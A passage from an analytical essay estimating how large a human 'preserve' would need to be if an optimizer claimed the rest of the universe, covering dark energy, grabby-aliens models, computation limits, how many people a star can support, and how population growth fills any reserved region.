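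The model gives no date for the turnaround either. A collapse would limit how long a preserve could last, whereas in standard cosmology the Milky Way holds together and its inhabitants can stay until the stars burn out. The number of galaxies reached would also be a poor measure of the optimizer's resources. Contraction brings galaxies closer, so probes might reach more of them, but the optimizer would have little time to use the last ones. The preserve has its galaxy from the start, while the optimizer needs tens of billions of years to reach most of its galaxies. If the universe ends early, in a crunch or a rip, the preserve therefore has a larger share of all the energy anyone ever uses.

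| Dark energy from now on | Farthest reach of light (billion light-years) | Milky Way's share of galaxies | What ends the preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom, $w = -1.1$ | 14.3 | $8 \times 10^{-11}$ | Big Rip in about 115 billion years |
| Constant, $w = -1$ | 16.5 | $5 \times 10^{-11}$ | Its stars burn out |
| Slowly thinning, $w = -0.9$ | 19.4 | $3 \times 10^{-11}$ | Its stars burn out |
| Fading to nothing | No limit | $5 \times 10^{-12}$ after 100 billion years, then falling | Its stars burn out |
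| Turning negative | Depends on the date of collapse | Uncertain | Big crunch, if it comes before the stars burn out |

### Models of expanding civilizations

If dark energy fades, the optimizer's expansion has no natural limit, and it will eventually meet any other expanding civilization. In standard cosmology, a civilization might be the only one within its reach. How likely this is depends on how often expanding civilizations appear, and nobody has ever observed one.

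Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, set out a simple model. Civilizations appear at random places. Some of them launch self-copying probes and fill a sphere that grows at a constant speed until it meets another such sphere or cosmic acceleration cuts it off. Let $f(t')$ be the rate at which expanding civilizations appear per unit of volume at time $t'$, and let $V(t', t)$ be the volume that one of them has filled by time $t$. The fraction of space that is still empty is

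$$g(t) = e^{-\int_0^t f(t')\,V(t',t)\,dt'}$$

The integral is the average number of spheres that would cover a random point if they could overlap. Because the spheres appear independently, the chance that none covers the point is $e$ to the minus that number.

The main unknown is how often civilizations appear. Olson and Ord consider rates from $10^{10}$ down to $10^{-100}$ human-stage civilizations per cubic billion light-years per billion years, and treat every power of ten in that range as equally plausible. The only firm observation, that nobody has filled the Milky Way, rules out the highest rates.

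*Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (Olson, 2018) narrows the range by assuming that humanity's arrival time is fairly typical. Expanding civilizations leave no empty galaxies for latecomers, so the more often they appear, the earlier the last civilizations like ours must arise. Humanity's arrival time can therefore be used to estimate how often they appear. Olson's 81 scenarios combine nine expansion speeds, three histories of planet formation and extinction, and three assumptions about how late humanity is. In nearly all of them, the nearest visible galaxy-spanning civilization is at least 250 million light-years away. If these civilizations expand at 90 percent of light speed, we should expect to see less than one in the whole sky, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that nobody is there.

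*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by the economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors, gives more specific numbers. It starts from the idea that evolution had to pass several *hard steps*, each of which usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of passing $n$ such steps by time $T$ is proportional to $T^n$. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Small stars can last two thousand times as long as the Sun, so most civilizations should arise around them in the distant future, and humanity looks strangely early.

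Their explanation is a deadline. "Grabby" civilizations will soon fill the universe, and anyone who arises independently has to do so before then. The model has three inputs:

- The number of hard steps comes from the timing of events in Earth's history. They use 6 as a middle value and consider 3 to 12 plausible.
- The appearance rate comes from treating today's date as a typical starting date for a grabby civilization.
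- The expansion speed comes from our empty sky.

The third inference depends on how fast grabby civilizations expand. In the model, they already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe. If they expanded slowly, we would see their regions, many of them larger in the sky than the full Moon. If they expand at nearly the speed of light, their frontier follows closely behind the first light from them, so almost any civilization near enough for us to see would already have reached us, and we would not have arisen. Because we see no such regions, Hanson and colleagues conclude that the speed is probably more than half that of light.

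With these inputs, each civilization ends up with $10^5$ to $3 \times 10^7$ galaxies, and one starting from Earth would meet a rival in 200 million to 2 billion years.

### The Milky Way's share with rivals

One galaxy makes up only $3 \times 10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ of such a domain, though that is 700 to 200,000 times its share of the whole affectable universe. These domains have radii of roughly 230 million to 1.5 billion light-years, so rivals would stop the optimizer long before changes in dark energy made much difference.

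At the stellar density Gott and colleagues estimated, the Milky Way has between about $10^{-7}$ and $5 \times 10^{-5}$ of the stars in a domain. Its share of the smallest domain would be 1 percent under the assumptions of Hanson and colleagues, who count it as a thousand average galaxies because they assume it has $10^{11}$ stars and an average galaxy has $10^8$. However, their figures imply about 7 million stars per cubic megaparsec, hundreds of times fewer than Gott and colleagues estimated.

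Cook (2022), in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, gives two worked examples in which Earth's civilization controls only part of what it could affect. In the first, about 7,000 grabby civilizations arise in each volume the size of the observable universe, and Earth's would control 0.1 percent of everything it could affect, or about 20 million galaxies. The Milky Way's share of that total is $5 \times 10^{-8}$. In the second, about 150 civilizations arise per volume, Earth's would control 31 percent, and the Milky Way's share is $2 \times 10^{-10}$.

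### Objections to the inference

The most serious objection is that the answer depends on how we should reason from our own existence, which philosophers disagree about. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, we should reason as if we were randomly chosen from the observers who actually exist. Cook thinks Hanson and colleagues implicitly use this assumption, but fails to reproduce their result with it. Cook's calculation instead gives about an 85 percent chance that there are no grabby civilizations in the region we can affect. Under the *self-indication assumption*, we should reason as if we were randomly chosen from all possible observers, which favors worlds with many observers in our position. With this assumption, Cook's model makes it almost certain that there are grabby civilizations in that region.

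After Hanson replied, Cook conceded that the first estimate of the number of hard steps had ignored evidence from evolution. Cook still maintains that the deadline works only in a narrow range of cases, where there are enough rivals to set a deadline but not so many that they leave no room for us.

The likelihood of rival civilizations also depends heavily on whether planets of small, long-lived stars can support advanced life. If they can't, humanity is not especially early, and its timing needs less explanation. Cook finds that if we were certain that they can, rivals would be likely even under the self-sampling assumption.

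The empty sky is also ambiguous evidence about how fast civilizations expand. Olson and Ord find that the self-indication assumption favors slow expansion, because slow expanders leave more room for civilizations like ours to appear. The adjustment divides the prior probability of each speed by the cube of that speed. Someone who initially thought 10 and 90 percent of light speed equally likely would then favor the lower speed by 729 to 1, although a search of the sky that found nobody would reverse part of the shift. At a tenth of light speed, the Milky Way's share is $5 \times 10^{-8}$ even without rivals.

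The inference from an empty sky that grabby civilizations expand quickly also fails if the changes they make are hard to see, as Hanson and colleagues accept. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions the assumption that an expanding civilization is highly visible.

None of this gives a reliable probability that the optimizer would have rivals. It seems reasonable to treat the total without rivals as an upper limit and the totals from Hanson and colleagues as a pessimistic case.

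### Why rivals make a late start more costly

A delay puts a thin outer layer of the reachable region beyond the optimizer's reach, and if there are rivals, it also gives them time to advance.

Suppose two civilizations expand toward each other at speed $v$. If one of them starts later by a time $\tau$, the other covers an extra distance $v\tau$ in the meantime, and the place where they meet moves by half of that, $v\tau/2$. For a civilization with rivals on every side and a domain of radius $r$, the fraction of the volume lost is about

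$$\frac{3v\tau}{2r}$$

Without rivals, a delay of $\tau$ removes a fraction of about $3c\tau/R$ of the domain, where $R$ is 16.5 billion light-years. A contested domain is much smaller, so the same delay removes a larger fraction of it. At half the speed of light, the fraction lost is about 3 times as large for the largest domains in Hanson and colleagues' range and 18 times as large for the smallest.

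However, fewer galaxies are lost because there are fewer to lose. Setting aside one average galaxy loses as much as a delay of about 70 years in the largest domains and about 3,000 years in the smallest.

A long enough delay would leave no galaxy to reserve. If two frontiers would otherwise meet in 200 million to 2 billion years, a rival that encountered no resistance would reach the Milky Way in roughly twice that time. In the simulations by Hanson and colleagues, the earliest civilizations tend to end up with the largest domains, while late starters get the gaps between them.

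Galaxies that cosmic expansion carries out of reach are of no use to the optimizer, but the harm of losing galaxies to a rival depends on what the rival does with them. Cook points out that a rival with similar values could put them to good use, in which case the moral loss from starting late would be smaller than these fractions suggest.

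## What a human population of fixed size would use

About 8.1 billion people were alive in 2024, and the United Nations expects some 11 billion by the end of the century, so ten billion is a convenient size for a fixed population. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) puts the world's energy use at $2 \times 10^{13}$ watts, or about 2,500 watts per person, including heating, transport, farms and factories. At the same average, ten billion people would need $2.5 \times 10^{13}$ watts, about $6 \times 10^{-34}$ of the $4 \times 10^{46}$ watts of light that Ord estimates all the stars in the affectable universe emit.

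The Milky Way gives off more than $10^{24}$ times as much light as the population would need, so on this first estimate one galaxy is far more than enough. But people in a preserve would probably want to live much better than today's average, some of them might be uploads, and all of them would need a supply that lasts. Starlight may also be the wrong resource to measure.

### Starlight, mass and computation

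A civilization could catch most of a star's light with a *Dyson sphere*, a swarm of solar collectors around the star, which the physicist Freeman Dyson described in 1960. Starlight is therefore a natural unit for the energy a population can draw on, but it is only a small part of the energy that stars contain. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that the Sun turns only 0.07 percent of its mass into light over its lifetime. Matter spiraling into a black hole heats up and radiates, and Ord notes that this can convert 5.7 percent of its mass into light, about 80 times as much. For a civilization that could feed stars to black holes, the starlight that escaped before it arrived would be only a small share of the available energy.

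Mass is the broadest unit. According to Sandberg and colleagues, stars make up only 0.8 percent of the matter that coasting probes could reach if they left at 99 percent of light speed. Nearly all the rest is dark matter and thin gas, which may be unusable.

The Milky Way's share is similar whether we count all this matter or just the stars, because the Milky Way also contains gas and dark matter. If its total mass is a trillion times the Sun's, the figure Sandberg and colleagues use for a galaxy, it holds $9 \times 10^{-11}$ of all the matter in that region. Counting galaxies gave 1 to 2 times $10^{-10}$ at the same speed. Usable energy could easily be a thousand times larger or smaller depending on technology, but the share stays about the same as long as the same technology works in every galaxy.

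For uploads, and for hedonium if it runs on computers, energy matters mainly because it powers computation. The amount of computation possible per joule depends on the hardware and ultimately on thermodynamics.

### The least energy that computing takes

Suppose a computer erases one bit, meaning that it resets a memory cell to zero whatever the cell held before. Two possible states become one, so the cell's entropy, a measure of its disorder, falls by $k \ln 2$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so something else has to gain at least as much. If the surroundings at temperature $T$ absorb it, they must take in heat of at least

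$$E = kT \ln 2$$

This is *Landauer's limit*. At room temperature it is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so one joule is enough for at most $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ erasures. Sharma uses $10^{12}$ arithmetic operations per joule as a realistic figure for AI hardware in 2026. An arithmetic operation involves many bits, so the gap is smaller than the ratio of these two numbers, but it is still several orders of magnitude.

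A computer can avoid Landauer's limit for most of its work by keeping its intermediate results, copying out the answer and then retracing its steps, which erases nothing. It still has to erase bits when it corrects errors, and errors are unavoidable over long periods. Even a very advanced civilization would therefore have to spend the energy that Landauer's limit requires on some of its operations.

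The energy required is proportional to temperature, and the universe is cooling. The cosmic microwave background is now at 2.7 kelvin, and its temperature falls in inverse proportion to the scale factor. Dyson (1979), in *Time Without End*, used this kind of reasoning to argue that life could adapt to ever lower temperatures and continue forever on a finite store of energy. He was considering a universe that expands forever without accelerating. In standard cosmology, the accelerating expansion produces a faint radiation that never fades, which sets a minimum temperature of about $3 \times 10^{-30}$ kelvin. The background will reach that temperature in about 1.4 trillion years.

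### Whether to wait for a colder universe

At that floor, one joule could erase about $10^{30}$ times as many bits as it can at today's background temperature. The Earth's mass, converted to energy then, would power more computation than the mass of the observable universe would if converted now. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that a civilization that wants to compute as much as possible should gather resources early and use them late. They offer this as a reason nobody has seen aliens, who may be dormant until the universe cools.

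They expect the practical gain to be smaller. Below about $10^{-8}$ kelvin, which the background radiation will reach in 270 billion years, quantum effects cause more errors than heat does, so further cooling no longer makes memory more reliable. A joule could by then erase about 300 million times as many bits as today. Closer to the temperature floor, even a computer the size of a supercluster of galaxies would take $10^{17}$ years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. Ord treats the full gain as an upper bound, since it may be impossible to build hardware that works reliably at such temperatures.

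Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that there is no reason to delay computing, at least for a very long time. In their view, a computer can dump its entropy into anything that is not yet as disordered as it could be, and it is a mistake to assume that it must use the background radiation. For example, an engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power the erasures and push the entropy into the cold object until both are at the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends only on how much more entropy the pair could absorb at the start. Each bit of that spare capacity, called *negentropy*, allows one erasure at any background temperature, so the computer loses nothing by starting now.

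The universe is full of such opportunities because stars are hot and most other things are cold. Waiting for the background radiation to cool would help only after a civilization controlled all the matter it could reach and had brought it to a uniform temperature. Even then, it could enclose some of the radiation in a large box and use that as the cold object.

The reply seems right about the thermodynamics. Sandberg confirmed that Bennett and colleagues had summarized the original argument fairly, and the flaw they point to does not depend on engineering details. They agree that a colder universe is useful. In their simple model, matter that has reached a uniform temperature can still support more erasures as the background gets colder, and a civilization that computes in the meantime keeps this advantage. They are unsure whether the advantage would hold in a more realistic model of an expanding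 universe.

It makes little difference to the preserve who is right about timing. Suppose good timing multiplies the computation from each joule by $m$, and the optimizer would get $mE$ from all the reachable energy $E$. If it gives up a share $s$ of that energy, it gets $(1-s)mE$. It therefore loses the fraction $s$ of its computation for any value of $m$, which may be as large as $10^{30}$.

The answer changes slightly if the preserve is defined as a fixed number of people rather than a fixed region. Uploads running in the cold might need far less energy, so their share could shrink. Biological people would not save energy this way, because their bodies have to stay warm however cold space becomes.

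Pleasure doesn't have to be collected in one place, so an optimizer that makes hedonium could use every galaxy separately and late. The total against which we measure the preserve therefore stays the same, even though a single galaxy can compute so much later on. The optimizer might not want the other galaxies if it were running a computation that had to produce one combined result. Ord points out that distant galaxies would have to send in their answers before expansion cut them off, while the universe was still fairly warm. A billion of them might contribute no more than one galaxy could do alone in 500 billion years.

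### How many people a star could support

Estimates for biological people differ by a factor of 200 billion. Most of the difference comes from whether people have to live on planets.

Bostrom's most cautious estimate counts only people living on planets. He assumes that one star in ten has a planet that is or could become habitable, that each such planet has a billion inhabitants for a billion years, and that each person lives for a century. That makes $10^{16}$ lives per planet and an average of $10^{15}$ per star. Multiplying by $10^{20}$ reachable stars gives $10^{35}$ lives, the number that Pablo also reports from Bostrom's later work with Dafoe and Flynn. These assumptions imply an average of only a hundred million people per star at any one time. Elsewhere Bostrom has assumed ten billion people around an average star, which is also conservative and would mean that a fixed population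 of ten billion needs only one star.

Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, starts from energy instead. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as the Earth intercepts. If the Earth can support 11 billion people, all of the Sun's light could support about $2 \times 10^{19}$. They would live in artificial habitats in space, which Newberry expects to be cheaper to build than settlements on other planets. Taking apart a planet with the mass of the Earth would provide enough material, about 300 tons per resident.

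For the Milky Way, Newberry proposes multiplying the Sun's figure by the number of stars and gives the result as $10^{25}$. That seems to be a slip, because with 100 billion stars the product is $2 \times 10^{30}$. The corrected figure is probably somewhat too high, since the average star is dimmer than the Sun.

Bostrom's estimates for uploads are much larger. He assumes that planet-sized computers built with advanced nanotechnology and powered by one star could perform $10^{42}$ operations per second, and that $10^{17}$ operations per second is enough to run one human brain. Each star could therefore support $10^{25}$ uploads. A century of life for one upload takes about $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group post about his book, gives at least $10^{85}$ operations for everything we could do with the resources of space, from which Bostrom gets his total of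 $10^{58}$ digital lives.

A star like the Sun emits $4 \times 10^{26}$ watts, so each of Bostrom's uploads would use 40 watts, about twice as much as a human brain. The hardware would have to perform $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ operations per joule. That is 2,500 times the figure Sharma uses for 2026, but within the range he gives for the brain.

Newberry assumes that a digital person would need 20 watts, the same as a brain, and that 1 percent of the Sun's light would be available, which would support about $10^{23}$ people. Sharma estimates that today's chips, powered by all of the Sun's light, would provide $4 \times 10^{22}$ "brain-equivalents" of computing power. He does not suggest that this would amount to that many minds.

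The table compares these estimates. The last column assumes 100 billion stars in the Milky Way, the lowest common figure.

| Estimate | People per star | Stars needed for ten billion people | People in the Milky Way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, a billion people around one star in ten | $10^{8}$ | 100 | $10^{19}$ |
| Bostrom, average star | $10^{10}$ | 1 | $10^{21}$ |
| Newberry, all of the star's light | $2 \times 10^{19}$ | $5 \times 10^{-10}$ | $2 \times 10^{30}$ |
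| Sharma, uploads on 2026 hardware | $4 \times 10^{22}$ | $3 \times 10^{-13}$ | $4 \times 10^{33}$ |
| Newberry, uploads on 1 percent of the light | $10^{23}$ | $10^{-13}$ | $10^{34}$ |
| Bostrom, uploads on advanced hardware | $10^{25}$ | $10^{-15}$ | $10^{36}$ |

The Milky Way could support a billion times as many people as the preserve would contain even by the estimate in the first row, and $10^{26}$ times as many by the estimate in the last.

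### How much computation an upload needs

The figure of $10^{17}$ operations per second is the weakest part of the estimates for uploads, since nobody has emulated a human brain. Sharma finds values from $10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$ in the literature, depending on which events are counted as operations. Counting only the signals that cross synapses, the connections between neurons, gives the low end. Including what happens in the branches of each neuron, and then the slower chemical signals, raises the estimate.

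The amount of computation needed to emulate a human brain is still very uncertain, because no one knows which biological details a faithful emulation has to include. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave estimates ranging from $10^{15}$ operations per second for a coarse model to $10^{30}$ for one that tracks how protein complexes are distributed and $10^{43}$ for one that follows single molecules. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews the field and does not settle on a number.

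The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends heavily on how much detail the model includes. The simplest model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe tracks only the neuron's voltage, makes it fire when the voltage crosses a threshold, and takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. A model that also tracks the channels through which charged atoms enter and leave the cell takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond. For the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain, the first model needs $3 \times 10^{14}$ to $3 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second and the second needs around $10^{17}$. Neither figure includes the synapses. Splitting every neuron into a thousand separate compartments would raise the second figure to about $10^{20}$, though two to five compartments may often be enough.

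Simulating individual atoms would take far more computation. Zanichelli and colleagues consider this unrealistic even for one neuron and expect emulations to rely on simpler models.

Memory and the speed at which data can move between chips may be tighter constraints than processing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues report that these two are now the bottlenecks for simulations of whole mammal brains. Sharma estimates that a human brain stores about $10^{15}$ bytes, so ten billion uploads would need $10^{25}$ bytes. That is about 50 times as much data as the world held in 2024, but a trivial amount for a civilization that can build planet-sized computers.

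By Bostrom's figures, ten billion uploads need $10^{10} \times 10^{17} = 10^{27}$ operations per second, which is $10^{-15}$ of what one star could supply. At 40 watts each, they would draw 400 gigawatts, which is less than ten times what the world's data centers used in 2024 and $10^{-35}$ of all the starlight in the affectable universe.

The result holds up well unless emulation requires extreme detail. If every upload needed $10^{30}$ operations per second, ten billion of them would take up 1 percent of one star's computing capacity. With chips no better than today's, they would need all the light of 25 Suns, which is less than a billionth of the Milky Way's. They would need the computing capacity of 100 billion stars, about the whole galaxy, only if each required $10^{43}$ operations per second. If each required $10^{17}$, ten billion uploads on today's chips would need $10^{15}$ watts,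 or half a percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

### A ladder of preserves

We can also ask what each natural region, such as a star or a galaxy, would provide for ten billion people. In 1964 the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed classifying civilizations by whether they command the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Ord adds a level for the affectable universe, which makes it easy to calculate what share of that universe each lower level represents.

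| Preserve | Power (watts) | Share of all starlight | Power per person (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | $2 \times 10^{17}$ | $5 \times 10^{-30}$ | $2 \times 10^{7}$ |
| The Sun | $4 \times 10^{26}$ | $10^{-20}$ | $4 \times 10^{16}$ |
| The Milky Way | $4 \times 10^{37}$ | $10^{-9}$ | $4 \times 10^{27}$ |

The sunlight reaching the Earth would provide each person with 8,000 times the power an average person uses today. People couldn't take all of it, because plants and the climate also depend on it, but 1 percent would provide 80 times as much energy as we use now. A preserve of this size would take up almost none of the optimizer's resources, though its inhabitants could pursue few projects beyond their own planet.

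If the population used the Sun's entire output, each person would have 2,000 times the power that all of humanity uses today. It is hard to say what anyone would do with this much. The preserve Bostrom suggested could be one hundred-billionth the size and still provide that much power.

If ten billion people divided the Milky Way equally, each would get between 10 and 40 stars, depending on how many the galaxy contains, with a midpoint of 25. Whether anyone would be happier with 25 stars than with a ten-billionth of one depends much more on what people want than on physics.

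The Milky Way's share in this table is 20 times the average galaxy's, partly because it is larger than most galaxies and partly because Ord's rounded figures for starlight fit poorly with the star counts. The star counts give a share of about $10^{-10}$, which is probably more accurate.

These shares would all be larger if the optimizer could reach fewer galaxies. In the pessimistic case from Hanson and colleagues, rival civilizations confine it to about 100,000. The Sun would then produce about $2 \times 10^{-15}$ of the starlight in the optimizer's domain, and the sunlight reaching the Earth would be about $10^{-24}$ of that starlight. A preserve just large enough for a fixed population would still be a negligible share, even if a whole galaxy would not.

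The boundary of a galaxy-sized preserve would also change as galaxies merge. Newberry expects the Milky Way to collide with the Andromeda galaxy in about 4.5 billion years, which would add roughly a trillion stars. Ord expects the two to have merged within 150 billion years at the latest, and the dwarf galaxies around them to have joined by 450 billion. A preserve meant to last would have to include Andromeda from the start, or people and the optimizer would have to divide the merged galaxy. Keeping the two galaxies apart is probably not worthwhile, because Sandberg and colleagues conclude that moving a galaxy out of the way would generally waste too much ordinary matter. Adding Andromeda would multiply the number of stars in the preserve by about five, but its share of the reachable universe would still be only around a billionth.

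### How long the supply would last

A permanent preserve has to last as well as supply enough power at any given time, and this matters more for a small preserve than for a large one. The Sun has about five billion years left before it swells into a red giant, while Newberry assumes that galaxies will stop forming many new stars in ten trillion years. A population of ten billion that lasted ten trillion years, with each person living for a century, would include $10^{21}$ people in total.

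At today's average energy use per person, ten billion people would need $8 \times 10^{33}$ joules over ten trillion years, which is as much as the Sun gives off in eight months. If each person used a million times more, the total would equal about 650,000 years of the Sun's output, a small part of what it will still produce.

The difficulty is storing the energy, since unused sunlight escapes into space. It could be kept as matter. Ord describes releasing energy by dropping matter into a black hole. With this method, less than a millionth of the Earth's mass could meet the energy needs of ten billion people for ten trillion years at today's average use per person. This would require a suitable black hole and engineering that no one knows how to do.

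Moving to another star would be simpler. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years because they use their fuel so slowly. One with a thousandth of the Sun's brightness would still give each of ten billion people twice the power that all of humanity uses today. When it burned out, a galaxy would have billions of others. A preserve smaller than a galaxy would need only a few such stars, as long as someone set them aside in advance.

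## How population growth fills any reserved region

Nothing guarantees that the people in a preserve would stay at ten billion. If their number grows by a fixed percentage every year, they will outgrow any region, however large. Let $N$ be the population today, $g$ its yearly growth rate, and $K$ the *carrying capacity*, the largest population that the region can support at a stated standard of living. After $t$ years there are $N(1+g)^t$ people, and the region is full when that number equals $K$. Solving for $t$ gives

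$$t = \frac{\ln(K/N)}{\ln(1+g)}$$

The time needed to fill a region grows with the logarithm of its capacity, so capacity has little effect on it. At 1 percent growth, making a region ten times larger adds 231 years, whether the region started as a planet or a galaxy. The growth rate matters much more, since halving it roughly doubles the time.

### Eight billion people growing at 1 percent a year

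At Bostrom's figure of ten billion people per star, a galaxy of 250 billion stars can hold $2.5 \times 10^{21}$ people. A population of eight billion growing by 1 percent a year would reach that number in about 2,700 years if travel took no time. The actual rate in 2026 is 0.83 percent, according to Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026), and at that rate it would take 3,200 years.

Estimates of how many biological people the Milky Way could support range from $10^{19}$ to $2 \times 10^{30}$. At 1 percent annual growth, using the highest estimate instead of the lowest little more than doubles the time needed to fill the galaxy, from 2,100 years to 4,700.

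The same arithmetic applies to total energy use, whether it rises because there are more people or because each person uses more. *The future of growth* (Vinding, 2017) describes a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy, who assumed growth of 2.3 percent a year, or a factor of ten per century. At that rate, humanity would need the Sun's entire output within 1,350 years and the light of every star in the galaxy within 2,500. Switching to another fuel would not help for long. Even if people could turn all the galaxy's ordinary matter outside stars into new stars without using any energy, this growth could continue for only about 50 more years.

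### The limit set by the speed of light

Nobody could spread through the Milky Way in 2,700 years, because it is more than 100,000 light-years across. Settlers who left the Sun in every direction at the speed of light would have spread across a sphere with a radius of $t$ light-years after $t$ years. Its volume grows with the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually overtakes any power of time.

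To find out when this happens, assume 0.004 stars per cubic light-year, which is about the density near the Sun, and again ten billion people per star. Room runs out when

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 1.01^t = 10^{10} \times 0.004 \times \frac{4}{3}\pi t^3$$

The left side is the population and the right side is the capacity of all the stars in the sphere. The two sides are equal after about 1,900 years, when $1.1 \times 10^{18}$ people would be living around 110 million stars. The equation also has a meaningless solution in the first few years, when the sphere contains no star except the Sun. After 1,900 years, more than 99.9 percent of the galaxy would still be empty, but too far away to relieve the crowding.

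For the first 300 years, the number of stars within the frontier grows faster, in percentage terms, than the population. After that the population grows faster, and it takes another 1,600 years to use up the spare room. Settlers who traveled at a tenth of light speed would run out of room after only 1,000 years, with about 17,000 stars. Multiplying or dividing the capacity per star by ten moves the 1,900-year date by less than 300 years. The Milky Way is a fairly flat disc with fewer stars above and below it, which makes the date a little earlier.

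From then on, either the population has to grow more slowly or people have to live with less. Settled space grows by a fraction $3/t$ in year $t$, which is 0.16 percent in year 1,900 and 0.03 percent in year 10,000. If the population kept growing by 1 percent a year, by year 2,500 it would be about 200 times as large as the settled stars could support at the original standard of living.

Living standards could fall a great deal before anyone went hungry. But even at Newberry's density of about $2 \times 10^{19}$ people per Sun-like star, the population would run out of room after a little more than 4,000 years. Accepting that density would lower living standards by a factor of two billion and delay the limit by about as long as the time since the early Roman Republic.

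Better technology might raise the region's capacity, but continued growth would probably still reach physical limits. Robin Hanson, whom Vinding quotes, points out that the world economy now doubles about every 15 years. If it continued to do so for 3,000 years, every atom in the galaxy would have to support an economy as large as one person's today. Vinding concedes that the physics behind such limits could be wrong, since someone might find a way to draw energy from an unknown source or reach other universes, but it seems unwise to rely on that when planning a preserve.

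### How fast uploads could multiply

Bostrom estimates that one star could power $10^{25}$ uploads. Ten billion uploads would reach that number after 50 doublings, because $2^{50}$ is about $10^{15}$. A biological population growing at 1 percent a year would take about 3,500 years to double 50 times.

Software can be copied almost instantly, so the supply of computers limits how fast a population of digital minds can grow. Shulman and Bostrom expect manufacturers to keep building hardware as long as the minds running on it earn enough to pay for it. Population changes that take humans several centuries could then happen within a fraction of a human lifetime. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes an economy of uploads, which he calls *ems*, that doubles in less than a month. Ems reproduce by exact copying, often in whole teams, and most are temporary copies deleted after a short task.

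If a population of ten billion uploads doubled every month, it would fill the Sun's capacity in four years and two months, before a light signal sent at the start could reach the nearest star. Travel would help uploads even less than it helps biological people. Within ten years, ships moving at light speed could reach about 17 stars, which would provide room for four more doublings, but the population could double 120 times in that period.

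A doubling every month is probably too fast for the later stages, which would first require building planet-sized computers and a swarm of collectors around the Sun. But slower construction would not make the uploads any less crowded, because they can copy themselves faster than anyone can build computers. There would always be as many uploads as the existing hardware could run.

### What happens to wages

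Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that if population can grow faster than output, wages fall until they barely keep workers alive. On Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan calls this model a colossal failure for biological humans, who have become much richer as their numbers have grown. But he thinks it fits minds that can be copied.

If an upload earns more than its computer costs to run, the upload or its owner can profit by making another copy, which then competes for the same jobs. Copying stops being profitable only when competition has pushed the wage down to the cost of the hardware. In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson adds each copy's share of the training cost and whatever it takes to get at least two uploads to compete for the job. The resulting wage would be far below what a human needs to survive.

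Competition would also affect what uploads want. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) argues that cheap copying would make Darwinian selection of human values powerful again. Uploads who value life even when it is hard or short would make the most copies, and soon most uploads would be like them. He still expects total wealth to rise. In *The Age of Em*, biological humans live comfortably at the edges of the upload economy, even though most uploads work nearly all the time.

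The preserve would have value for its inhabitants, though their future would be very different from the one Bostrom had in mind. Lives that are crowded and full of work may still be worth living, and Hanson thinks the uploads would agree.

### How little time extra galaxies would add

If humanity received all 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe and the optimizer kept none, the population could double only 34 more times than it could in one galaxy. Even that generously assumes that every galaxy is as large as the Milky Way. The table ignores travel time and uses the same capacities as above, with 100 billion stars per galaxy for the uploads.

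| Population | Doubling time | Time to fill the Milky Way | Time to fill 20 billion such galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 0.1% a year | 690 years | 26,500 years | 50,200 years |
| People, 0.83% a year | 84 years | 3,200 years | 6,100 years |
| People, 1% a year | 70 years | 2,700 years | 5,000 years |
| People, 2% a year | 35 years | 1,300 years | 2,500 years |
| Uploads | 1 month | 7 years | 10 years |

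Doubling the preserve's share of the reachable universe gives its population exactly one more doubling time before the preserve is full. At 1 percent growth a year, a doubling takes 70 years. The population would fill the second galaxy in 70 years, the third and fourth in the next 70, and the last ten billion galaxies in the final 70.

The extra galaxies help an exponentially growing population even less once travel time is included. The population runs out of room within 1,900 light-years of the Sun, and owning the whole universe would not help at that date because it could not yet have reached more distant space.

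A larger preserve helps people who are willing to grow only as fast as the frontier moves. Expanding at light speed, they would fill the Milky Way within 100,000 years but take tens of billions of years to fill the affectable universe. However, they would have to limit their population growth severely, to 0.003 percent a year by the time they had crossed the galaxy. No share is therefore enough unless something limits reproduction, in which case a small share is sufficient.

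### Whether people would limit themselves

At the moment people seem to be limiting their numbers without any rule requiring it. *World Population Prospects 2024*, the United Nations' current edition, projects that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, below the 11 billion in older projections. The UN puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. Women now have 2.3 children on average, and in more than half of all countries they have fewer than 2.1, the number that keeps a population constant in the long run without migration.

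Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, expect the decline to start sooner. They write that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, 2026). After fitting a model to 236 countries, they found that the country-specific trend in fertility is downward in 219 and leveling off in none, and they see nothing in an economy that would push fertility back up to 2.1 children per woman. They put the population peak in 2056, according to Aris (2026) in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

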